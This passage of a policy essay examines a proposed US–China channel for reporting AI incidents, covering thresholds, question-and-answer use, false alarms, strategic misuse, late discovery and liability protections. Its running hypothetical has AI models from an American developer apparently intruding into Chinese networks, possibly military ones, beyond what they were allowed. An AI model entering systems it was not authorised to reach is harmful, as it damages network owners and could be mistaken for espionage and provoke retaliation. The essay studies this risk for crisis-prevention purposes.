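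The Hangzhou case would probably fall outside Elmgren and Koh's definition too, since it would not need an urgent large-scale response. Their high threshold is sensible in one way, because important incidents would be hard to notice in a channel that carried every fault AI companies investigate. But an incident can do little damage and still carry a high risk of misunderstanding. A brief intrusion at a Chinese weapons laboratory might break nothing and still look like espionage. A fault that shut down an online shop for a week would do more damage but would not alarm the security ministry. The definition should therefore also cover any incident that the affected government could easily mistake for a deliberate act by the other government.

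The example also suggests that the channel should carry questions as well as warnings. Suppose the Chinese company spots the intruder on Monday and traces it to American servers on Tuesday, but OpenAI doesn't discover what its models did until Friday. A channel that carried only warnings would go unused all week. If Beijing could send the server addresses on Tuesday and ask whether an American company was responsible, CAISI could ask the leading developers, and OpenAI would know which records to check. Washington might have an answer by Wednesday, and even a reply that it was still looking would be better than no reply.

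If the models had entered a military network instead, Chinese officials would have been much quicker to suspect an American intelligence agency. They would also have been more reluctant to ask, because the question would have revealed what their defences had detected and what the intruder had reached. The channel would matter most in this case, but it would also be hardest to use. If officials had only minutes to respond, even a perfect channel might not help, because no company could read its records that fast. Each government would then be better protected by a decision, made in advance, not to retaliate over an unexplained intrusion alone.

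### False alarms, late discoveries and blame

A government could send its own hackers into a rival's network and, if caught, falsely report a runaway AI agent. The Track 2 group in Thailand had expected that nobody would believe such a claim without earlier groundwork. A channel would make the lie slightly easier to tell by providing an official way to report it.

But the receiver can check the message. If Washington reports that a certain model used certain servers between two and five in the morning, Chinese investigators can compare this with their own records. A message is especially hard to explain as a cover story if it arrives before any accusation and mentions a break-in the other side had not noticed. A bare statement that it was an accident, sent after Beijing complained, deserves little weight. The shared template should therefore require times, server addresses and the steps the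 company took to stop the model. These details would make a false report harder to prepare and easier to expose later, but they wouldn't prove that nobody ordered the break-in, since a spy agency could supply accurate server addresses for its own operation.

Real espionage causes a subtler problem. If Washington answered promptly whenever an American company's model had done something unintended, its refusal to answer on another occasion would suggest that an intelligence agency was involved. Neither country's intelligence agencies would like that. Elmgren and Koh try to avoid the difficulty by excluding hostile state acts from the channel, but a government asking about an incident doesn't yet know whether it was one. Both governments would probably keep the right not to answer, which would make the channel less reassuring.

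A government could also use alerts strategically by sending too many. It could report trivial faults to look cooperative, or send a made-up question to find out which models the other side was running and how quickly it noticed problems. Kimmel, the former diplomat, recalls that earlier talks between the two countries descended into "energetic airings of grievances", and the same could happen to an alert line if officials used it to complain about hacking. Regular reviews would expose most of this misuse, but only after it had gone on for a few months.

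Late discovery is harder to fix through the channel's design. Elmgren and Koh admit that neither country has a well-developed system for reporting AI incidents at home, but they would start on the channel anyway because building those systems could take too long. That is reasonable because a late warning can still correct a wrong conclusion. In most plausible cases, a government would spend days or weeks deciding how to respond to a break-in, though a late warning can't help if the response comes within the hour.

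Companies will also hesitate to admit fault. A developer that reports an intrusion could face lawsuits, lose customers and give its critics an argument for regulation. Officials on both sides would worry about looking careless or weak. After the 2001 collision, the argument over who was to blame kept the 24 American crew members on Hainan for 11 days. It ended with a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death and for landing without permission, but did not accept responsibility for the crash.

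The two governments could agree on wording like that in advance. A notice might state what a model had done, and both sides would accept that sending it was not a confession and did not settle who should pay. In the United States, Congress might also have to prevent a company's report from being used against it in court if the company reported quickly and, perhaps, had not been reckless. That protection would be unpopular with victims, and it would not cover a Chinese company or a lawsuit in a Chinese court.

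If each side sent a short monthly report on minor faults, leaving out anything that could help an attacker, the first serious notice would be less embarrassing, and the officials sending and receiving it would already know one another's names. An alert line that officials open only in a crisis is also risky, because if Washington calls and nobody answers, American officials may take the silence as a sign that Beijing meant to do harm.
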